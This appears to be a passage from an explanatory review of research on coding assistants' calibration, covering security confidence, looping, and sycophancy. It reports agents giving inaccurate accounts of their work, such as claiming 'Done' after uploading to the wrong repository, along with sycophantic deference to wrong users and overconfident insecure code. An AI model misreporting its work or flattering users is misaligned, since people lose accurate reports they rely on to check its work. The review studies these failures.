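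Asking an agent to look for bugs can improve its calibration even if it finds none. If most patches fail, lowering every estimate brings the average closer to the actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search had made it less confident in both by about the same amount. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two agents were detecting real bugs, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

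For GPT, simple recalibration worked much better than the prompt. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and whether each answer was correct, then uses the curve to convert each estimate into a more realistic probability. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. But recalibration leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, and GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates must all lie fairly close to 35%. As with the agent that gives a constant 22%, a team can use these estimates to predict how much of the agent's work will fail, but they give little help in deciding which patches to check. The method also needs past tasks with known results.

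A single curve may not suit every kind of change. Lin and colleagues sorted code revisions into groups of similar examples and fitted a separate curve to each group. This improved calibration mainly for changes made in response to review comments, and less for bug and security fixes.

Asking a second assistant for its opinion may not help much, because agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and the shared prediction was right in only 13% of those. When the agents looked for bugs instead, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. Favouritism towards their own code doesn't explain the models' optimism. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models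 overrated both sets.

### Security

Many security flaws cause no error, so a warning from the assistant would be especially valuable. Siddiq and colleagues collected 36,000 pieces of Python code from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, on 100 tasks designed to invite a particular weakness. They counted code as secure only if it passed its ordinary tests and withstood an attack. At most 17.3% of any model's code met both conditions.

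When the models stated a probability that their code was secure, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. Token probabilities, available for only two of the models, were far less well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80. They measure how predictable the text is, and an insecure line can be predictable because it is very common. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who used the lowest token probability rather than the probability of the whole sequence, and recalibrated it first.

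In 33.9% of all its answers, GPT-4o-mini wrote insecure code and gave it a confidence of at least 80%. Siddiq and colleagues describe this in their discussion as the share of confident answers that were insecure, but by their formula it is a share of all answers. The risk of relying on a confident answer is therefore higher than 33.9%. Only about 14% of the model's code was secure, so even if every secure answer had been confident, roughly 70% of the confident answers would have been insecure.

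Part of the measured overconfidence comes from the wording of the question. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its ordinary tests, yet code that failed those tests counted as insecure. Restricting the comparison to working code largely removes this mismatch. It reduced ECE by 31% to 39%, to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and 0.15 for Gemini, so the models were still overconfident. Siddiq and colleagues recommend running the tests before asking about security, which would have discarded the 46% to 86% of answers that failed them.

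The models were even less well calibrated about whether their code worked. About 36% of GPT-4o-mini's code worked, 54% of Gemini's and 14% of Qwen's. Adding the reported overestimates to these rates gives an average stated confidence of roughly 92%, 97% and 91% respectively, so Qwen was about as confident as the others despite having the lowest success rate. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that many security flaws are visible in the code itself, while whether a program runs depends on things the model doesn't have access to, such as missing libraries and configuration.

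Calibration was even worse in real projects. On 125 tasks that asked for a fix to a known vulnerability, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.70 and 0.73 for all three models. Patches that would not build accounted for 45% to 82% of the increase. These tasks asked for repairs, while the other set asked for new code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in a larger project. None of the models was a leading model when the study appeared, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

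### Unfamiliar programming languages

An assistant is trained on far more Python than COBOL. If its confidence doesn't fall along with its competence, people who use rare languages will get more wrong answers, stated just as confidently.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) is named after the finding in psychology that people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was closer to their accuracy, and sometimes below it. Weaker models were also more overconfident than stronger ones.

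The plots in the paper support this pattern better than its main statistics do. Several of its tables define overestimation as the gap between the confidence a model states and a confidence ranking based on which of two questions it chooses to answer, so the measure leaves out actual performance. In these tables, the gap grows as performance improves, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim. The paper also describes the effect as much weaker when models write code, although the correlations it reports for that task are only slightly lower.

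Models may be more overconfident in some programming languages simply because they state about the same confidence in all of them but make more mistakes in some. The models in Siddiq and colleagues' study behaved much like this when judging whether their code worked. Whatever the cause, a confident answer about Prolog deserves less trust than the same answer about Python. But the evidence comes from older models and mostly from quiz questions, and it doesn't show how large the difference is for a coding agent today.

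### Reports of work not done

Few programmers ask a coding agent to rate its confidence as a percentage. They read the agent's report at the end of a task on what it changed and whether it worked. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports against the record of what the agents had done. The reports came from public session logs that Baumann and colleagues collected. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 of those 162 contained three or more such claims.

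Tang and colleagues' lower figure covers only episodes in which a developer objected, while Yang and colleagues sampled reports regardless of whether anyone had objected. Yang and colleagues also use a broad definition, which counts an agent's claim that a fix works as unsupported if the agent hasn't checked, even if the fix does work. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the labels. They say the figure applies to their sample, not to the whole collection.

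Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected when users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. In others, it had misread a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or made up a technical explanation. Most of the agents had done real work but claimed more than it showed, rather than fabricating outright.

One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the contribution the user wanted to update had not changed. In another session, an agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check had run, but on the previous version, and the new one had not started. A third agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. It tested the plugin in isolation with a stand-in for the real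 program, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user it "should start normally", but the plugin hung when the user immediately tried it.

Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only problems that someone noticed. Unnoticed ones may cause trouble later, for example when another agent takes over the work and relies on the report.

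Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other AI agents from a written specification, then tested the results on cases the coding agents had not seen. In 6 of the 42 final reports on agents built from scratch, the coding agent claimed to have completed work when its own records showed otherwise. The same was true of 3 of the 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent.

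That is about one report in seven, well below Yang and colleagues' figure. Much of the difference may arise because Wang and colleagues counted only completion claims that the records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that lacked support. The newer models may also be more accurate, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

All nine contradicted reports had claimed success, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine cases are very few, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success. In 13 of 33 projects that added features to an existing agent, the agent that the builders delivered also reported outcomes that its own logs or files contradicted. These results are evidence of false claims, but they don't measure calibration, because nobody asked these agents how likely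 they were to be right.

Checking a report against the session log seems to be easier than predicting whether a patch will work. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that uses their list of common errors and searches the log for evidence on each claim in a report. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the checker's errors, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

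### Why training may reward guessing

An assistant that had learned to say "I don't know" would make fewer false claims, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary grading discourages that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so training or selecting models by their scores favours the ones that guess.

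A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* if it answers. With no penalty this is positive for any *p* above zero, so even a wild guess pays. Now set the penalty to *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering pays when

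*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% means losing 3, and 90% means losing 9.

Benchmarks that only count solved tasks give zero both to an agent that says it can't fix a bug and to one that submits a broken patch. Under this rule, an agent that succeeds on 22 of 100 coding tasks scores 22 points by submitting everything and 0 by declining everything. If each wrong submission instead lost 3 points, so that submitting was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, submitting everything would score 22 − 3 × 78 = −212 points.

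A penalty in the instructions helps only if the model can estimate its chances of success fairly well. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT's average estimate was 73%, but its success rate was 35%. If it used that average to decide whether to submit, with a threshold of 70%, it would submit its patches and lose about 1.2 points per task. A penalty during training might work better, because the model could learn from its losses to decline more often.

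A coding agent can also test a guess by running it, whereas someone who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question can only guess or decline. This should weaken the argument when it is applied to code, at least where the mistake is an invented function.

However, running code shows only how it performs on the cases tested. Wang and colleagues gave their builders two sample cases to develop against. In 11 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, but the same agents averaged 9.9 on new cases. A builder that took its sample score as proof of success would have been badly wrong, even though the score came from running the code.

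Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave a coding agent business tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. One task required the agent to buy only from American suppliers. Odoo records each supplier's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the supplier's name. The code ran without errors. With either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had met the requirements. Ivanov and colleagues propose that training on code causes this, because a crash or a failed test gives a clear signal while a misunderstood requirement gives none. The model may therefore learn to treat a task as finished once the code runs.

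Their explanation fits the false reports that Yang and colleagues found, many of which followed real tests that had passed. It is still a hypothesis from a small case study by a company's own staff. Neither group trained a model under different rewards to see whether its claims changed.

Telling agents to test more thoroughly is a simpler approach. Wang and colleagues asked builder agents to write extra test cases and run the whole agent before delivering it. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, a gain within the normal variation between attempts, and barely changed on another.

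Yang and colleagues suggest grading an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator could compare three reports on the same finished code, one that overstates the progress made, one that is accurate and one so cautious that it understates real progress. The code would get the same marks each time, but only the accurate report would get full marks. The overcautious report would lose marks because otherwise an agent could score well by claiming nothing. Nobody has yet shown that training on such grades works, and Yang and colleagues see a risk that agents would learn to write inaccurate reports that the grader fails to catch.

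## Why does an assistant repeat a fix that has already failed?

When an assistant wrongly reports success, the user usually pastes in the error and asks for another fix. In the Quillsheet conversation, the assistant answered the second request by suggesting `merge_duplicates` again, which had already failed.

Repeating a fix is a fault only if the fix actually failed. A user can reject a good fix by mistake, and an assistant that then abandons it is being sycophantic.

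### Four kinds of repetition

| Kind | What happens after the first error |
|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The assistant recommends `quillsheet.merge_duplicates(sheet)` again, unchanged |
| Reworded repeat | The assistant imports `merge_duplicates` by name and then calls it, so the code looks new but still needs the missing function |
| Alternation | The assistant switches to `combine_rows`, and when that fails it goes back to `merge_duplicates` |
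| Agent loop | A coding agent runs the same script or opens the same file over and over, with no progress |

Comparing text finds identical repeats but misses reworded ones, so the measured rate of repetition depends heavily on how repetition is defined. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work, distinguishes a duplicated step, in which the agent makes nearly the same call again although nothing has changed, from a cycle of steps such as A, B, A, B. It exempts planned batches, commands whose output changes over time, and repeated test runs, since running the same tests after every edit is normal.

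### How often coding agents get stuck

The largest count of these loops comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside their editor. For *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the records of about 42,800 agent runs from five weeks. It looked for runs in which the agent made similar calls three or more times in a row, kept editing the same file, or reasoned at length without making progress. It flagged 2,232 runs, or 5.21%. The researchers required at least 80% of the flags to be correct, so up to a fifth may be false alarms, and the count excludes any loops the model missed.

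Claude Sonnet 4.5 looped in 2.18% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 3.59%, although Opus was better at following instructions. Developers may have given Opus harder work, so the higher rate doesn't show that Opus itself is more prone to loops.

Loops are much more common in some tasks outside programming. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same situation. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 tasks and failed 30 of those. In a set of 100 cooking tasks, it repeated steps in 51 and failed 44 of those. Failed tasks would tend to contain more loops even if loops did no harm, because an agent that hasn't finished keeps going and has more chances to repeat itself.

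### The failed answer stays in the conversation

A language model continues the text it is given, which includes the failed fix. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes lead to further ones. They used a simple task to isolate the effect. The model received a dictionary that gave a number for each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

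Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Small error rates add up over a long task even if the model never gets worse. At 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of 100 turns without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This per-turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on.

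They then replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones and varied how many of these were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further. Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

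Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for success during training makes it less likely to continue the pattern it is given.

This experiment shows that errors make further errors more likely, but not that a model repeats the same error. It also involved adding numbers rather than fixing code. The researchers looked for a similar pattern in annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks. Judging by hand, they estimated that it appeared in about 20% of failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld, and they concede that these judgements are subjective.

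In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming ones, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the assistant could attempt an answer at any point. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. On Python functions, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6% to 72.6%, and the reasoning model o3's fell from 86.4% to 53.0%.

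Most of the loss was in consistency. For each instruction, the researchers ran ten conversations and compared the best with the worst. Scores near the top of the range fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

One follow-up experiment nearly isolates the effect of the old conversation. After revealing the pieces one by one, the user restated them all in a final message. The table compares results from this approach with results from giving the same list in a new conversation, on four of the six kinds of task.

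| Model | Full list in a new conversation, % | One piece per turn, % | One piece per turn, then the full list, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The final user message contains the same facts in the first and last columns. But when the earlier exchange, including the model's own premature answers, came before that message, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower.

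Laban and colleagues also found signs that models build on those answers instead of discarding them. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, averaging 850 characters against 668. An assistant that keeps editing its failed code could easily produce reworded repeats, though the researchers didn't count them. Their simulated user only added information and never reported an error, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond when told that a fix has failed.

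The two studies had different results for reasoning models. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost about as badly as the other models. This may be because the tasks differ. In the adding task, a model can ignore its past mistakes and still do the next step correctly, but with a half-specified program it has to revise what it has already written. Programming help is usually more like the second task.

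### When the assistant lacks information

The error message in the Quillsheet conversation shows only that the module has no attribute called `merge_duplicates`. A typo, an old version of the library, a renamed function or a function that never existed could each produce it. If the assistant assumes the function was renamed, it will suggest another name, and the next error will be just as uninformative.

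In longer work, the first visible error can come well after its cause. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on command-line tasks. The agents used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them independently.

In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never got back on course, though it might still have been able to. It took until about step 16 for half to show any outward sign of trouble. An agent that reacts to a late error by changing its most recent code may therefore be working in the wrong place, where more attempts won't help.

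These failures came mainly from mistakes in what the agent knew or assumed. *ProcCtrlBench* similarly argues that agents duplicate steps because they can't tell whether their last call answered their question. An agent may then reopen the same part of an unchanged file.

Sometimes an assistant repeats a failed fix because it lacks the fact it needs. If it never learned Quillsheet's function names and can't read the documentation, every name it offers is a guess, and it is much more likely to produce some guesses than others. It can therefore repeat a wrong name even when the conversation contains no earlier failed answer. In the repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, the same invented package names often came back even though each prompt was sent in a new conversation.

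### Undoing and redoing the same edit

Too little history can also cause repetition. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked a model to find and fix bugs in a program, then repeated the request on each new version. The model saw only the current code, not earlier edits or test results. The researchers started with 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, some correct and some not, and checked each new version with hidden tests.

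In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed a "+ 1" from a line that calculated a length, then put it back on the next pass with a new explanation of why the line was wrong. Since the model always gave the same output for the same input in this test, it would have repeated these two edits forever. Some cycles like this alternated between a correct program and a broken one.

The opposite fault, changing code that already works, was an even bigger problem. In the table, the repair rate is the chance that a pass corrects an incorrect program, and the damage rate is the chance that it breaks a correct one. The repair rates come from runs that began with incorrect programs, and the damage rates from runs that began with correct ones.

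| Model | How it edits | Repair rate, % | Damage rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One small change per pass | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Rewrites the whole file | 10.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One small change per pass | 0.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewrites the whole file | 1.9 | 9.9 |

Whether another pass helps depends on how many programs are already correct. Suppose a pass repairs a fraction *α* of the broken programs and breaks a fraction *β* of the correct ones. It then breaks more programs than it repairs when the share already correct is above *α*/(*α* + *β*). For Gemini rewriting whole files, this threshold is 0.101/0.266, or about 38%, so a pass over a batch in which half the programs work will do more damage than repair. With small changes, the threshold is only about 7%.

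Small changes also led to more and longer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the model tends to write a program one way and can do so consistently when it rewrites the whole file. When it is allowed to change only one part, the new part can conflict with the rest, and the model then "fixes" the conflict on the next pass.

Researchers found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that corresponds to the model's judgement that code contains a bug. Pushing the activations one way along this direction stopped the model from making any edits. This protected every correct program but left every incorrect one unrepaired, so it made the model less likely to edit but no better at recognising bugs.

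Both models are small, and a programmer who pastes in errors gives an assistant much more information. The setup is more like a user repeatedly asking "any more bugs?" and accepting every change. The Claude Code bug that cleared the model's earlier reasoning is a similar case.

### The Debugging Decay Index

If failed attempts make later ones worse, each new attempt should be less useful than the one before. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe this decline with an exponential curve:

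*E*(*t*) = *E₀* × e^(−*λt*)

*E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, which the researchers normalise so that each attempt counts on its own. *E₀* is the starting value, for which they use the share of problems that the model solves with its first answer, before any debugging. The decay rate *λ* determines how quickly later attempts lose their value. From it they calculate when effectiveness will have fallen by a chosen percentage *θ*:

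*t_θ* = ln(100/(100 − *θ*))/*λ*

They round this up to a whole number of attempts. The index consists of *E₀*, *λ*, *t_θ* and *R²*, a measure of how well the curve fits the data.

Suppose 100 programs are failing, and successive attempts repair 40%, 16% and 6.4% of those that remain (these numbers are invented). The first attempt leaves 60 failing programs, the second about 50 and the third about 47. Each attempt is 0.4 times as effective as the previous one, so *λ* = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Effectiveness has fallen by 80% after ln 5/0.92 ≈ 1.8 further attempts, which rounds up to 2. If the decline continued at this rate, about 45 programs would never be repaired, no matter how many attempts the model made. If each attempt instead repaired 40% of the remaining programs, about 22 would still be failing after three attempts.

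Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The curve fitted 14 of them well and three poorly. Among the 14, *λ* ranged from 0.34 for Codestral to 1.33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and effectiveness fell by 80% within two to five attempts. The remaining model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 93.9% of the problems with its first answer and essentially all within two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve. Leading models have improved a great deal since, so testing them usefully would require harder problems.

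The repair rate can fall with each attempt even if failed attempts do no harm, because models tend to fix the easy bugs first. Suppose that 50 of the 100 failing programs have easy bugs, which any attempt repairs 80% of the time, and that the model can't repair the other 50. The first attempt repairs 40 programs, or 40%. The second repairs 8 of the remaining 60, or 13%, and the third repairs 1.6 of the remaining 52 on average, or 3%. The rates fall almost as they do in the first example, although no attempt has affected any other.

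The decay rate alone can't separate this effect from repetition, and Adnan and Kuhn didn't count how often a model offered the same fix or compare bugs of equal difficulty. Their test of fresh starts gives some indirect evidence. At the point indicated by *t_θ*, they deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts, including the first answer.

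| Model | No fresh start, % solved | Fresh start after a 50% decline, % | Fresh start after an 80% decline, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
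| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

The average gain was about 4.0 percentage points with the earlier restart and 3.5 with the later one. If the remaining bugs were just too hard, deleting the conversation should have made no difference, so the history probably accounts for some of the decline, though it's unclear how much. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two small losses in the table amount to one problem each. The researchers also calculated the restart points from the same benchmark they tested them on. They didn't test six independent first answers, which would have shown whether the models gained anything from seeing their errors.

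### What helps

Starting a new conversation is the remedy with the most direct support, and it takes little effort. Laban and colleagues also recommend it, and suggest first asking the assistant to summarise everything the user has told it, then pasting the summary into the new chat. This keeps the requirements and leaves out the failed code. The summary should probably include what has already failed, since a model with no record of past edits can repeat them. None of these experiments tested whether mentioning a failed fix in a new chat stops the assistant from repeating it or makes repetition more likely.

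Starting a new chat doesn't help if the assistant lacks a fact. It might well invent `merge_duplicates` again, as the repeated package names suggest. The programmer can instead paste in the relevant page of documentation or the list of names in the Quillsheet module, which one line of Python can print. This advice follows from the cause, but there is limited direct evidence for it. Spracklen and colleagues reduced invented package names by adding package descriptions to the prompt, though they measured this on first answers rather than on attempts after a failure.

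When code runs but does the wrong thing, an execution trace can supply the missing information. A trace records what a program does as it runs, such as the value of each variable after each step. For the loop that deleted good rows, it would show the program comparing only the first column. Even with traces, later attempts can add less than earlier ones. Adnan and Kuhn cite LDB, a debugging tool that checks a program's execution step by step. It kept improving with more attempts, but the 15 attempts after the fifth added only 2.4% in total.

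Asking the assistant to check its earlier answers is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues tried this on the adding task, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Limiting attempts saves time and money, and two to five is a reasonable range if the Debugging Decay Index results carry over. But a limit only helps fix the problem if the user or agent then does something different. A strict limit also stops some work that would have succeeded. In *Stop Going in Circles*, the agent completed 14 of the 44 household tasks in which it had repeated itself.

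*TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a more flexible rule for coding agents. When a simple trigger detects possible trouble, a language model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. It is instructed to let the agent continue if the errors are changing or the problem is getting narrower. A programmer can apply the same test by hand, since a new error message often means progress, while seeing the same one for the third time is a good reason to stop. Zhao and colleagues' timings suggest that such checks will often come too late to save the current attempt, though restarting from clean code may still work.

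Meta's system, Wink, tries to redirect the agent instead of stopping it. A second model reads the record at regular intervals, and when it detects a loop, it adds an instruction to the conversation, such as to stop reopening an unchanged file and use the contents already there. Among 963 runs with a loop and only one such intervention, 94.29% recovered, as judged by another language model from the next 15 steps. This figure probably overstates how well the system works. An agent that kept looping would tend to trigger a second intervention and so be excluded from this group, and "recovered" means that the loop ended and the agent made progress, not that it finished the task.

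Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day experiment that split live use evenly between agents with and without Wink. Agents with Wink used less text per session, made fewer failed tool calls and needed fewer interventions from engineers, and all three differences were statistically significant. The comparison covers every fault that Wink detects, including ignored instructions, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from breaking loops.

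## Why does an assistant praise and agree with a user who is wrong?

When a user says a fix is wrong, an assistant should judge that claim on the evidence, dropping the fix if it has failed and keeping it if the user is mistaken. A sycophantic assistant defers to the user instead.

### Four forms in programming

In the Quillsheet conversation, the assistant accepted a false premise. The programmer guessed that version 3 had renamed `merge_duplicates`, and the assistant based its next answer on that guess. False premises are especially hard to correct when the question takes them for granted. For example, "What is the function called in version 3?" calls for a name, even though the correct reply is that there isn't one.

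An assistant can also abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. Suppose it explains that `list.sort()` sorts a list in place and returns `None`, Python's empty value. The user insists that the method returns the sorted list, so the assistant apologises and writes `rows = rows.sort()`. The line runs without an error and replaces the data with `None`.

In code review, the danger is that an assistant will praise code too highly. For example, a programmer asks for comments on a login function that inserts the username directly into a database query. The assistant calls the code clean and ready for production and suggests a clearer variable name, but doesn't warn that an attacker could type database commands into the username box.

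Sometimes an assistant goes along with a user's poor approach by not mentioning a better one. A programmer asks how to spread a slow search for duplicates across eight processors. The code compares each of 10,000 rows with every earlier row, which takes about 50 million comparisons. The assistant writes the parallel version, which still takes about 6 million comparisons per processor, and doesn't mention that a Python set would need only about 10,000 lookups. This form of sycophancy is the hardest to find in a log because everything the assistant wrote is correct.

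*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes a related fault in coding agents called over-compliance, in which an agent keeps changing code when no change is warranted. Each edit may look plausible, and the problem becomes clear only over the whole series.

Any of these answers could also come from ignorance rather than sycophancy. Asking a neutral question in a new chat would again help to tell which.

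### How preference training can reward agreement

The classic evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who studied assistants trained on human feedback. *Your Wish Is My Commit* reports that in this study the assistants often agreed with a user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments and gave up correct answers when users pushed back. The data on human preferences could reward this behaviour. Those models are long out of date, so the study is better evidence for the cause of this behaviour than for how often current assistants do it.

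In a common form of preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices. The chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

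Equal scores give a 50% chance. Now suppose two answers are equally good except that A agrees with the user, and raters choose A 60% of the time. Solving for the difference gives

*r_A* − *r_B* = ln(0.60/0.40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The agreeable answer therefore gets about 0.41 more reward. A slight preference for agreeable answers across many comparisons is enough to produce this difference, even if no rater wants flattery.

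The next stage of training makes the assistant more likely to write answers with high rewards. Developers often include a penalty, whose strength is *β*, for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the optimal result under this penalty multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/*β*). If it started out giving each answer half the time, it would then give the agreeable one 60% of the time with *β* = 1, 69% with *β* = 0.5 and 98% with *β* = 0.1. So when the penalty is weak, a mild preference among raters can make the assistant give the agreeable answer almost every time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and other rewards favor different behavior.

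Accuracy is one of those rewards. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time when both are equally agreeable. Being correct then adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reward. If the effects of accuracy and agreement add up, a correct answer that contradicts the user still scores 0.98 higher than an agreeable wrong one, and raters would choose it about 73% of the time. But if the mistake is hard to see and raters choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, being correct adds only 0.20, which is less than agreeing adds, so the agreeable wrong answer gets the higher reward.

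Programming has some protection against this, because developers can also reward a model for writing code that passes tests. A test can expose the line that replaces the data with `None`, but it doesn't measure whether a review was too kind or a design was good. Raters' preferences probably matter more for reviews and design advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the new version was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

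OpenAI admitted in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

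A modest change in the weighting of training signals can be enough to make the agreeable answer score higher than the candid one. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.31 higher, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 0.41 higher (both numbers are invented). The candid answer scores higher if training uses only the primary signal, but if it averages the two signals, the agreeable answer scores 0.05 higher.

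OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results comparing models trained with and without the thumbs signal. It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. The episode supports the preference-training explanation, but the evidence is a developer's account of its own failure, not an experiment.

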